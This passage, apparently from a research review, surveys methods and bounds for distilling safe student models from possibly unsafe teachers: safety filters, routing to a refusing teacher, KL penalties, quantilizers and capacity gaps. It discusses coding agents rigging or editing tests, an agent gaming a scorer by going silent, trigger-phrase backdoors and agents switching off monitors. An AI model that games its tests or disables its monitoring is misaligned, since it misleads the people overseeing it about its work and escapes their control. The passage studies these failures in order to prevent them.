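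Minimising $J + \lambda\Phi$, the more obvious approach, can leave the student slightly outside the safe set for any finite weight $\lambda$. Suppose the teacher steers at 1.0 and the safe limit is 0.6. The sum is lowest at $(1 + 0.6\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$, which is about 0.636 for $\lambda = 10$ and 0.604 for $\lambda = 100$. Separate safety steps avoid this compromise. If an imitation step pushes the student from 0.6 to 0.64 and each safety step halves the excess, three safety steps bring it back to 0.605, and eight to about 0.6002.

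| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Teacher, with the filter active while driving | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Student imitating the teacher | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Student imitating the filtered teacher | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Student trained on the sum of losses, best $\lambda$ | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Student with safety steps, corrections recalculated once per round | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
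| Student with safety steps, corrections recalculated every step | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The student that imitated the filtered teacher learned only from safe actions but still broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes. Small imitation errors can take a car across a boundary even when every demonstration stays inside it. Interleaving the safety steps reduced violations to 1.0% of episodes, with no loss of speed compared with plain imitation. The remaining violations occurred in seven of 720 episodes, all from two of the six training runs.

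Cao and Borrelli prove that the student's actions approach the safe set under certain conditions. The safe actions in each state must form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. If an obstacle blocks the middle of the road, for example, passing on the left and passing on the right are both safe, but their average is a collision. The filter must find the exact closest safe action, and the number of safety steps must keep growing. Finally, each safety step must move the student's actions consistently in the right direction. One network produces all the actions, so correcting it in one state also changes what it does in others. If these unwanted changes are at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the intended correction, the remaining distance $D$ from the safe set after $K$ steps satisfies

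$$D_K \le \rho^K D_0, \qquad \rho = 1 - b(1-\kappa),$$

where $b$ is the smallest share of the distance that a step tries to correct. With $b = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, eight steps remove at least 57% of the distance. With $\kappa = 0.94$, the bound guarantees only about 9%. (These values of $b$ are invented.) The guarantee also covers only the states in the training data, and a student may reach others.

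The racing experiment does not meet these conditions. Its safe sets are not convex, and its filter approximates the closest safe action by trying 57 candidates. Only 6–7.5% of the states needed correction, and 88–95% of the change in the student's actions, measured as squared distance, occurred in states that needed none. $\kappa$ is therefore about 0.94 or higher, which is too high for the part of the theorem that guarantees the student will stay close to the best safe imitation of the teacher.

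The improvement came mainly through the data. As in VIPER, the teacher labelled states that the student reached, so a safer student added safer states to the dataset. Cao and Borrelli trained a new student by plain imitation on the final dataset from an interleaved run. This student broke the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for one trained on the dataset from a plain run. A developer distilling an agent might get a similar benefit by correcting the student early, before its own attempts fill the training data.

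A 1% violation rate is still far too high for a hard prohibition. Cao and Borrelli describe keeping a filter active during use as a sensible fallback.

### Skill that depends on breaking the rule

Enforcing a constraint can also show that some of the agent's apparent skill came from violating it. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) put a filter around robot policies learned by imitation. The filter allows a planned movement only if the robot could stop safely afterwards. Otherwise, the robot follows a backup plan that the filter has already checked.

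In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a can from among other objects and put it in a bin. All 184 demonstrations were safe and successful, yet the students learned to push the other objects aside. One type of policy completed the task in 78% of episodes, but in only 58% without a violation. With the filter, its safe success rate rose to 68%, although it took nearly twice as long. Another type completed the task in 74% of episodes, and in 62% without a violation. With the filter, its safe success rate fell to 58%.

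The filter's effect varied widely between individual policies, from an 18 percentage point loss in safe success rate to a 16 point gain. Some of the best performers did well only because they frequently broke the rules. Some weaker policies improved, probably because the filter made them more cautious and they conflicted with it less often.

The same researchers found a larger effect in a maze, where a policy without the filter always reached the goal but did so safely only 15% of the time, compared with 97% with the filter. This result is weaker evidence about imitation, because the experimenters deliberately added a safety rule that the training data did not follow.

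A newer test found that safety and success improved together. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained robot policies to avoid dangerous movements such as poking an object with the gripper. They write each constraint as a cost $c_k(s,a)$ and train the student towards

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the original policy and $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly to discourage each violation. Suppose the original policy pokes an object 70% of the time and grasps it cleanly 30% of the time. If poking has a cost of 1 and $\lambda$ is 3, the new policy pokes it about 10% of the time.

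One policy's average success rate over seven simulated tasks rose from 45% to 73%, and the share of its attempts without a violation rose from 41% to 65%. Three other policies also improved on both measures. Most violations in these tasks were clumsy movements that made the task fail, whereas pushing clutter aside had helped the robot arm finish.

A coding agent can break a constraint by mistake or as a shortcut. Deleting the wrong file is usually a mistake, so preventing it should make the agent more useful. Editing a test is a shortcut, and an agent that stops doing it will pass fewer tests. A developer should therefore compare students by how often they complete tasks without breaking the constraint. Otherwise, the developer may reject the safer student for passing fewer tests, even if the other student passed the extra ones only by editing them.

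Wu and colleagues describe their method as reducing risk rather than providing a formal guarantee. One reason is that, when $\lambda$ and the cost are finite, the formula leaves some probability on any action the original policy might take.

### A second teacher for harmful requests

There is no formula a language model can follow to refuse a request for malware, but another model may already refuse well. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used such a model as a second teacher. To imitate an attacker, they first fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of a useful skill mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The model learned the skill but also answered most harmful requests.

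The student starts as a copy of this compromised model. The original model teaches it how to respond to harmful prompts, and the compromised model teaches it the task. At each token, with context $c_t$, the student's target is

$$q_t(\cdot) = \begin{cases} q_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid c_t) & \text{if the example comes from the task data,} \\ q_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid c_t) & \text{if it comes from the harmful prompts.} \end{cases}$$

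The loss is the forward KL divergence over the target's most likely tokens (50 in the researchers' standard recipe), plus one term for all the other tokens combined. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm is off-policy in the usual sense, because it scores text from the dataset rather than text the student generates.

The table shows results for a student that had to write database queries in SQL. Training and testing used each model's normal chat format.

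| Model | Correct SQL, before and after | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmful requests answered by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.1% → 62.6% | 62.1% → 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 69.6% | 61.6% → 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% → 68.9% | 63.3% → 5.3% | 2.4% |

The students kept their skill and refused harmful requests about as reliably as the original models. For Llama-2, 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful prompts were enough to achieve this. The second teacher supplies the refusals that are scarce in ordinary distillation data.

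Each teacher had a distinct effect. In a separate Llama-2 experiment, removing the task teacher lowered SQL accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% and barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Replacing the task teacher with a model that had learned SQL without the harmful examples raised accuracy to 69.2%. The student in these experiments already had the skill when training began, so the results do not show how well routing would teach a new one.

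The repaired Llama-2 student answered 2.4% of harmful requests in the chat format but 19.7% in a minimal prompt format. Guo and colleagues conclude that such repairs depend on the prompt. But the original model, which served as the safety teacher, answered 18.6% in the same minimal format, so the student mostly inherited this weakness from its teacher.

Using the wrong format for the repair did more damage. When the harmful training used the chat format and the repair used the minimal one, the student still answered 26% of harmful requests in the chat format after 6,500 repair examples. The same number of repair examples in the chat format reduced the rate to 1.8%. Developers should therefore include many formats in the repair data, particularly those in which the capable teacher has behaved badly.

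On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts, might also help. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a model that had learned safe behaviour from the start of its training into an ordinary model of the same size. The on-policy method made the student more resistant to attacks than off-policy distillation did, while mostly preserving its usefulness.

Routing by example is too coarse for an agent that behaves well for an hour and then edits a test. The prompt is an ordinary bug report, so the unsafe teacher supervises the whole trajectory, including the edit. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation for teachers with different specialities, and instead weights each teacher at every token. A teacher gets more weight when its predictions differ more from those of a shared reference model, because on average they differ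 more within its speciality. If a teacher specialises in cheating, this rule could give it the most weight just as it begins to cheat, since its predictions may differ most then.

The unsafe teacher can also pass on hidden traits through ordinary task examples, and the student picks up more of them from the teacher's full output probabilities than from its text. Routing protects the student only in situations that the developer has assigned to the safe teacher.

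### Which constraints developers can write down

The constraint "stay on the track" is easy to formalise because a simulator records the car's position and can predict where it will go. Bastani and colleagues' method requires equations describing the game and a precise definition of losing. Cao and Borrelli's method requires a set of safe actions in every state, and Wu and colleagues' requires a differentiable cost function. Jung and colleagues' method requires the positions and physical properties of the objects around the robot.

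Nobody can yet supply the equivalent for "do not deceive". Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude from it, and an agent's log records neither. Checking whether the sentence is true doesn't settle the matter, since a speaker can be honestly mistaken or can mislead with a true statement. There is also no obvious way to calculate the closest honest sentence to a deceptive one. A developer could have another model score deception, but any guarantee would then apply only to the score, and the student might learn to deceive in ways the scorer misses.

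Between these extremes are constraints that a developer can formalise only in part. "Do not change the files in the test folder" is precise, and ordinary file permissions can enforce it. But the developer wants to stop the agent from rigging the tests, and the agent can rig them without changing that folder, for instance by writing a special case into the program for each expected answer.

A constraint on KL divergence is easy to state for any language model, but it is useful only if the reference model is safe. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (*Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, 2025) reward a student for correct answers while limiting its total divergence from the teacher. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the best student stays within the limit. This constraint would be wrong for an untrusted teacher, because refusing to cheat when the teacher would cheat adds a great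 deal to the divergence, while copying the teacher adds nothing.

If a developer cannot state the constraint, the student has to infer it from demonstrations. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) tests this in a game where the player tilts a board to roll a ball to a target while avoiding forbidden areas. The student saw 40 games by a careful player but never saw the rules. With one forbidden circle and one line, it broke a rule about 0.09 times per game, compared with 1.99 for an agent trained only to reach the target. With seven circles and two lines, the student's rate rose to 1.71, so demonstrations alone did not make it obey reliably, even though the rules could be written in a few lines of code.

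## What close imitation guarantees about rare failures

The student in the board game had only 40 demonstrations. With many more, its loss would fall. A nearly perfect copy of a careful teacher is roughly as careful in its common behaviour. But if the teacher fails once in a million tasks, the student could fail far more often even with a tiny loss.

### From a small divergence to a failure rate

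Let $P_T(E)$ and $P_S(E)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student cause some event $E$ during a task, such as deleting a backup. The total variation distance (TV) between two models is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the KL divergence $D$ between the models' complete texts:

$$|P_S(E) - P_T(E)| \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

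The divergence of a complete text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Suppose the divergence averages 0.000001 nats per token and a task takes 200 tokens. Then $D = 0.0002$ and the bound is $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. If the teacher fails once in a million tasks, the bound still allows the student to fail in about 1% of them.

Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events. Sorting all texts into failures and non-failures cannot increase the divergence, so the two failure rates must also satisfy

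$$P_T \ln\frac{P_T}{P_S} + (1-P_T)\ln\frac{1-P_T}{1-P_S} \le D.$$

With the same numbers, the student's failure rate can be at most about 206 in a million. A student could come close to this limit by doing the forbidden thing in one task in 5,000 and copying the teacher exactly in the rest. If 0.0002 nats is the reverse KL, which penalises the student for doing things the teacher hardly ever does, the limit is about 63 in a million.

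Agents write far more than 200 tokens per task, and longer outputs leave more room for failure. The table assumes a teacher that fails once in a million tasks.

| Forward KL per token | Tokens per task | Highest failure rate, Pinsker | Highest failure rate, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | No limit | Over 99.9% |

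To guarantee that the student fails at most twice in a million 200-token tasks, a developer would need a divergence of about 0.0000000015 nats per token. This figure assumes the worst case, so a student with a higher divergence may still be safe, but its divergence would not prove it.

The bounds also assume that the developer knows the true average divergence over the tasks the student will be given in use, but in practice the developer estimates it from a sample. If the student misbehaves only on a kind of task that makes up one in 5,000, a held-out set of 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing none of that kind.

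### What sampling can find

Reading the teacher's demonstrations will probably not reveal such a rare failure either. If the teacher fails once in a million tasks, the chance that 100,000 sampled tasks include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A developer who inspects all 100,000 tasks and finds no failures can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 30 in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the developer would need to inspect about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

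Testing the student directly can limit its possible failure rate more tightly than a low loss does. A student that fails 206 times in a million, the most that a divergence of 0.0002 nats allows, would fail about 20 times in 100,000 test tasks. If the student fails none of them, the ceiling drops from 206 to about 30 in a million. This lower ceiling holds only if the test tasks resemble those in use and the tester recognises a failure on sight. A student that misbehaves only on a trigger phrase, as one of the teachers in the deletion study was trained to do, could pass any number of tests that lack the phrase. The developer also has to repeat the test after retraining the student.

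### Errors that compound

Developers often measure a student's errors step by step on the teacher's trajectories. This can badly underestimate how many errors the student will make when it acts alone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how far the errors can multiply.

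Suppose the student picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the teacher visits, and a task has $H$ steps. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$. That mistake may take it to a state the teacher never visited, where all its remaining actions could be wrong. Summing these possible mistakes over all steps gives roughly $\epsilon H^2/2$, and Ross and Bagnell's bound is $\epsilon H^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 200 steps, the student would make 0.2 mistakes per task on average if its mistakes didn't affect later steps, while the bound is 40.

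Quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before:

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With the same numbers, this comes to about 18 mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a student that must repeat one yes-or-no answer 200 times by copying its last answer. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip corrects it.

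DAgger, the procedure that VIPER builds on, addresses this problem by having the teacher label the states the student reaches. The number of extra mistakes over $H$ steps is then roughly $u H \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the states it reaches itself and $u$ is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within three steps ($u = 3$), 200 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ lead to about 0.6 extra mistakes.

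If the teacher cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. A coding agent can undo a bad edit in a few steps, but it cannot restore a deleted backup. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible failures, which hard prohibitions are often meant to prevent.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which plain imitation can also avoid compounding errors. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, the student sees only states the teacher would have seen until it first departs from what the teacher would do. The chance that their actions would differ at least once during a task is therefore the same whichever of the two is acting. The ordinary text loss, applied to whole trajectories, directly controls this chance.

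Suppose the developer trains on $n$ demonstrations and chooses among $M$ possible students, one of which matches the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected score falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{8R\ln(2M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible total scores. The number of steps does not appear. To apply this to rare failures, give a task a score of 1 if the student avoids the failure and 0 otherwise, so that $R = 1$. With a million possible students, 99% confidence and 100,000 demonstrations, the student's failure rate exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.15 percentage points. Bringing that down to one in a million would take about 153 million demonstrations, and a neural network has vastly more than a million possible settings.

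If the teacher chooses at random, as language models usually do, the guarantee has an extra term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This term depends on how much the teacher's score varies, so it is small for a teacher that almost never fails.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow as the episodes got longer. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex network.

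A student smaller than its teacher may be unable to match it exactly, and its errors can then compound again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this compounding is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can improve on ordinary next-token training. A student large enough to match the teacher exactly can also match the teacher's cheating, which is a drawback for safety distillation.

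### Choosing the best of the student's attempts

The simplest way to get better work than the student produces by imitation alone is to generate several attempts and keep the best. But selecting for good results can also select for a forbidden shortcut. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting this danger. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top share $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions an imitator might take.

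A quantilizer can make any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So, for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If the student breaks a constraint once in a million tasks, choosing from the top 10% of its attempts raises the rate to at most ten in a million, and choosing from the top 1% raises it to at most 100 in a million. Generating 100 attempts and keeping the best also has a limit of 100 in a million, since the developer can only pick a forbidden attempt if at least one of the 100 is forbidden. But if the developer knows only that the student's rate is below 206 in a million, the limit for the top 1% is about 2%.

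These figures apply when the quantilizer chooses among complete attempts at a task. If it instead chooses from the top 10% at each step, the factors of ten multiply, so six steps could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely. Taylor acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. They also do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

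*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee when the effects missing from the usefulness estimate can only be harmful. If those effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because selection might keep the base distribution's harms and lose the benefits that offset them. The post also rejects maximising usefulness minus a penalty for improbable actions, because an agent that does this tends to settle on a single action. If the base distribution contained that action one time in 10,000, the expected harm from it could grow 10,000-fold.

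### KL penalties and strong optimisers

Reinforcement learning after distillation selects much more strongly than this, because it changes the model itself to raise its reward. Developers commonly limit the change by penalising KL divergence from a trusted model. If the trusted model produces an event with probability $p$, an agent can make that event certain, and otherwise behave as the trusted model would when it occurs, with a total divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats. For a one-in-a-million event, this is only 13.8 nats. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.1 nats per token can diverge by 20 nats over 200 tokens.

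Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the problem is worse when the trusted model is itself an imitator, because an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose human demonstrators never perform some act, and a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.0001. The model's imitation loss is then only about 0.0001 nats above its minimum. An agent identical to this model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, since it sometimes does what they never do. Even an agent that always performs the act has a divergence of only 9.2 nats from the imitator.

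Their main argument has four steps.

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out every act its demonstrators would never perform, so it gives some of them meaningful probability.
2. An agent under reinforcement learning can seek out those acts if they earn reward.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "find whatever maximises reward and do it".
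4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour.

They make this precise with an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of its demonstrators and gives each one a weight that halves with each extra bit in its program. Any model that fits the past data has a counterpart that fits equally well, because it behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs and then maximises reward. If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, the counterpart has at least $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the original model, and an agent that adopts the behaviour it predicts adds only about 69 nats of divergence from the imitator. That total does not grow, however long the agent goes on acting.

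More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only switches that should already have happened. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows as data accumulates, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another experiment used Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a schoolteacher in conversation with a pupil, and an automatic scorer rewarded it for how positive the pupil's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the pupil's part and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

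With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the scorer gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred Mixtral's own conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Longer episodes with the same total budget did not make the silences rarer. A developer should therefore limit the total divergence over a task rather than the average per token.

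A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations looks like these. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can find and amplify simple behaviour that an imitator does not rule out. It does not test step 3, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning high reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion differently, by considering rewards with rare but enormous errors. Suppose a worthless output has a probability of one in a million, and the scorer mistakenly gives it a reward of a million. Raising its probability to 1% increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats and the average reward by about 10,000, so a modest KL penalty would not prevent it.

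### Replies and a possible repair

One objection is that the idealised imitator is nothing like a real neural network. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic, but see it as a formal model of very careful, open-minded prediction, so its failure is a warning about increasingly careful systems. They also defend KL as a measure because an agent with a finite KL divergence from the trusted model cannot bring about any outcome that is impossible under that model. A limit on total variation is much worse, because a 1% limit would let the agent put 1% of its probability on the most damaging act available, however unlikely the trusted model was to choose it.

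Another critic, commenting on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the penalty keeps each sentence natural but hardly affects long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to reward hacking. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, about Cohen and colleagues' paper of the same name, a commenter proposes applying the penalty to high-level summaries as well as to individual tokens. This might make a strange plan look improbable even if its sentences are ordinary, though nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

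Many developers have since dropped the penalty when training agents. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models, two Chinese families, do not use it. In Lambert's own work on a command-line agent, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Lambert argues that rewards based on checkable results are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than learned scorers. That may be true of mathematics problems with known answers, but coding agents have repeatedly rigged the tests that check their work.

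Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but switching to the imitator design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps several credible models of its demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose three models put the chance of archiving a file at 1, 0.9 and 0.7, and the chance of deleting it at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The imitator archives with probability 0.7, never deletes, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

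As long as the correct model is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. A toy simulation of a travel agency had about half a million possible models and roughly 12,300 client requests. The imitator asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left because of bad recommendations in any of the 20 runs.

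Nobody knows how to run this method efficiently for a large language model. It may also limit the imitator's skill. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that it works only until the developer wants something the demonstrator could not have done, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the restriction could limit superhuman performance. For safety distillation, the guarantee also depends on how safe the demonstrator is, because an imitator limited to what an untrusted teacher would do may still copy the teacher's harmful actions.

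### A constraint that matters once in a million tasks

Suppose an agent gets a chance to switch off its monitor in one task in a million, and the teacher always declines. A set of 100,000 demonstrations has about a 90% chance of containing no example of this situation. An average divergence of 0.0002 nats per task could come entirely from a divergence of 200 nats in that situation. A student that declined only one time in a billion would diverge from the teacher there by just 20.7 nats, so the loss is compatible with a student that takes almost every chance to switch off its monitor.

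Making the situation common in training is more efficient than reducing the average loss further. If one training task in ten offers a chance to switch off the monitor, an average forward KL of 0.0002 nats across all tasks means an average of at most 0.002 nats on those tasks, so the student can switch off the monitor in at most about 0.2% of them. If the real situations resemble the training ones, that means at most about two breaches in a billion ordinary tasks.

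This requires the developer to foresee the situation, build convincing versions of it and find a teacher that reliably declines. An untrusted teacher might decline only because it recognises the setup as artificial, so a trusted model should supply the refusals where it can. For situations nobody foresees, protection has to come from something other than the imitation loss. In a narrow task with a formal rule, it can come from verifying that the student follows the rule. The developer can also deny a coding agent the permissions it would need to switch off the monitor.

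## Teachers whose work humans cannot match or judge

A developer who stages dangerous situations for training has to recognise a good response to them. That becomes difficult when the teacher does work that few of the developer's staff could do, and coding agents are already close to doing such work. In METR's latest comparison of models with skilled humans, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026) report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the humans METR tested on coding and optimisation. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so another year at that pace would increase them tenfold, to almost seven working weeks.

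Models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The idea that safety distillation gets harder as the teacher becomes more capable combines four claims.

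1. The student may be too weak to copy the teacher.
2. Reviewers may be unable to tell good demonstrations from subtly bad ones.
3. A teacher that knows it is being distilled might shape its outputs.
4. A student that matches its teacher is no longer safe through weakness.

Many experiments measure how well weak students copy strong teachers, and there is some indirect evidence about reviewers. The claims about a teacher shaping its outputs and about weakness causing a loss of safety are based mainly on argument.

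### A student too weak for its teacher

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example of failed imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot learning to imitate the person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because this gives the highest chance that the robot and the person do the same thing and makes them hardest to tell apart.

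The usual distillation losses do not solve this problem. Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks the blocks quickly. Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks them slowly, which the person never does, and about 3.0 nats if the robot always fails. Suppose instead that the person stacks the blocks slowly one time in a million. Reverse KL is then lowest when the robot stacks them slowly with probability

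$$\frac{0.000001}{0.000001 + 0.05} \approx \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

The user wants a slow success, which the person almost never demonstrates. Christiano falls back on rewarding the robot for good results, or for actions that a rater thinks reproduce the intended behaviour. If an agent's rewards had taught it to cheat, this would bring back the original problem.

A student can also do harm by copying only part of a plan. Suppose a teacher moves a company's data to a new system in ten steps, and the fourth step deletes the old copy because the teacher can rebuild the data from logs. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time, and stops at its first mistake, finishes the plan in 35% of attempts. In another 31% ($0.9^4 - 0.9^{10}$), it deletes the old copy and never finishes rebuilding the data. The student would have been safer using a clumsier plan of its own that kept the old copy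 until the end.

Language models have a milder version of the problem, known as the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured it with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the student at first improved too, but eventually got worse. The divergence between them grew throughout, so the teacher was becoming harder for the student to imitate.

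Their formula predicts the student's loss on ordinary text, $L_S$, from the teacher's loss, $L_T$:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1} K, \qquad K = \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach by learning from the text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their data. As the teacher improves, the first term falls and the rest, which represents the student's failure to imitate the teacher, rises.

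When the teacher is a much stronger learner than the student, the large bracket is close to 1 and the formula simplifies to $L_S \approx L_T + K/L_T^{c_0}$. This is lowest when

$$L_T = (c_0 K)^{1/(c_0+1)}.$$

With invented values of $c_0 = 2$ and $K = 4$, the best teacher for the student has a loss of 2 and gives the student a loss of 3. A more capable teacher, with a loss of 1.5, gives the student a loss of about 3.28. If $K$ is halved, by enlarging the student or training it for longer, the best teacher is one with a loss of about 1.59. A more capable student can therefore make use of a more capable teacher. Busbridge and colleagues stress that the gap between teacher and student is in the ability to learn, not only in size. Some of the students they trained outperformed their teachers.

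In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 problems and averaged each student's scores over five benchmarks. They compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. They also compared two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote long, reflective reasoning and one that wrote short solutions.

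| Qwen2.5 student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher and from short solutions, while students with 7 billion parameters or more did better with the stronger teacher and long reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one part long reasoning to four parts short, higher than with either alone. The gap was generally larger for small base models than for instruction-tuned ones. This is a slight concern for Greenblatt's proposal, which starts from a base model, although his student would be far larger.

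These comparisons leave out how good the students were before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added that baseline to the mathematics experiments and found that most of the students had got worse, so the experiments had largely been comparing how much worse the students became. The data also included only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

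Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were much better than the students, and used every correct solution from each teacher. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed some sign of a capacity gap. In a comparison of short and long reasoning, only 2 of 10 tasks showed some sign of a gap. When one teacher was far better than the other at a task, its students were better than the other's or about as good. Most results come from single training runs and small test sets, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that a developer should usually prefer the stronger teacher, after checking that distillation helps.

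Developers can also narrow the gap between teacher and student by starting with a weaker teacher and moving to stronger ones as the student improves. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, in which the weaker teachers can be earlier checkpoints of the final teacher. If the final teacher became unsafe late in training, its early checkpoints might also be safer sources of demonstrations.

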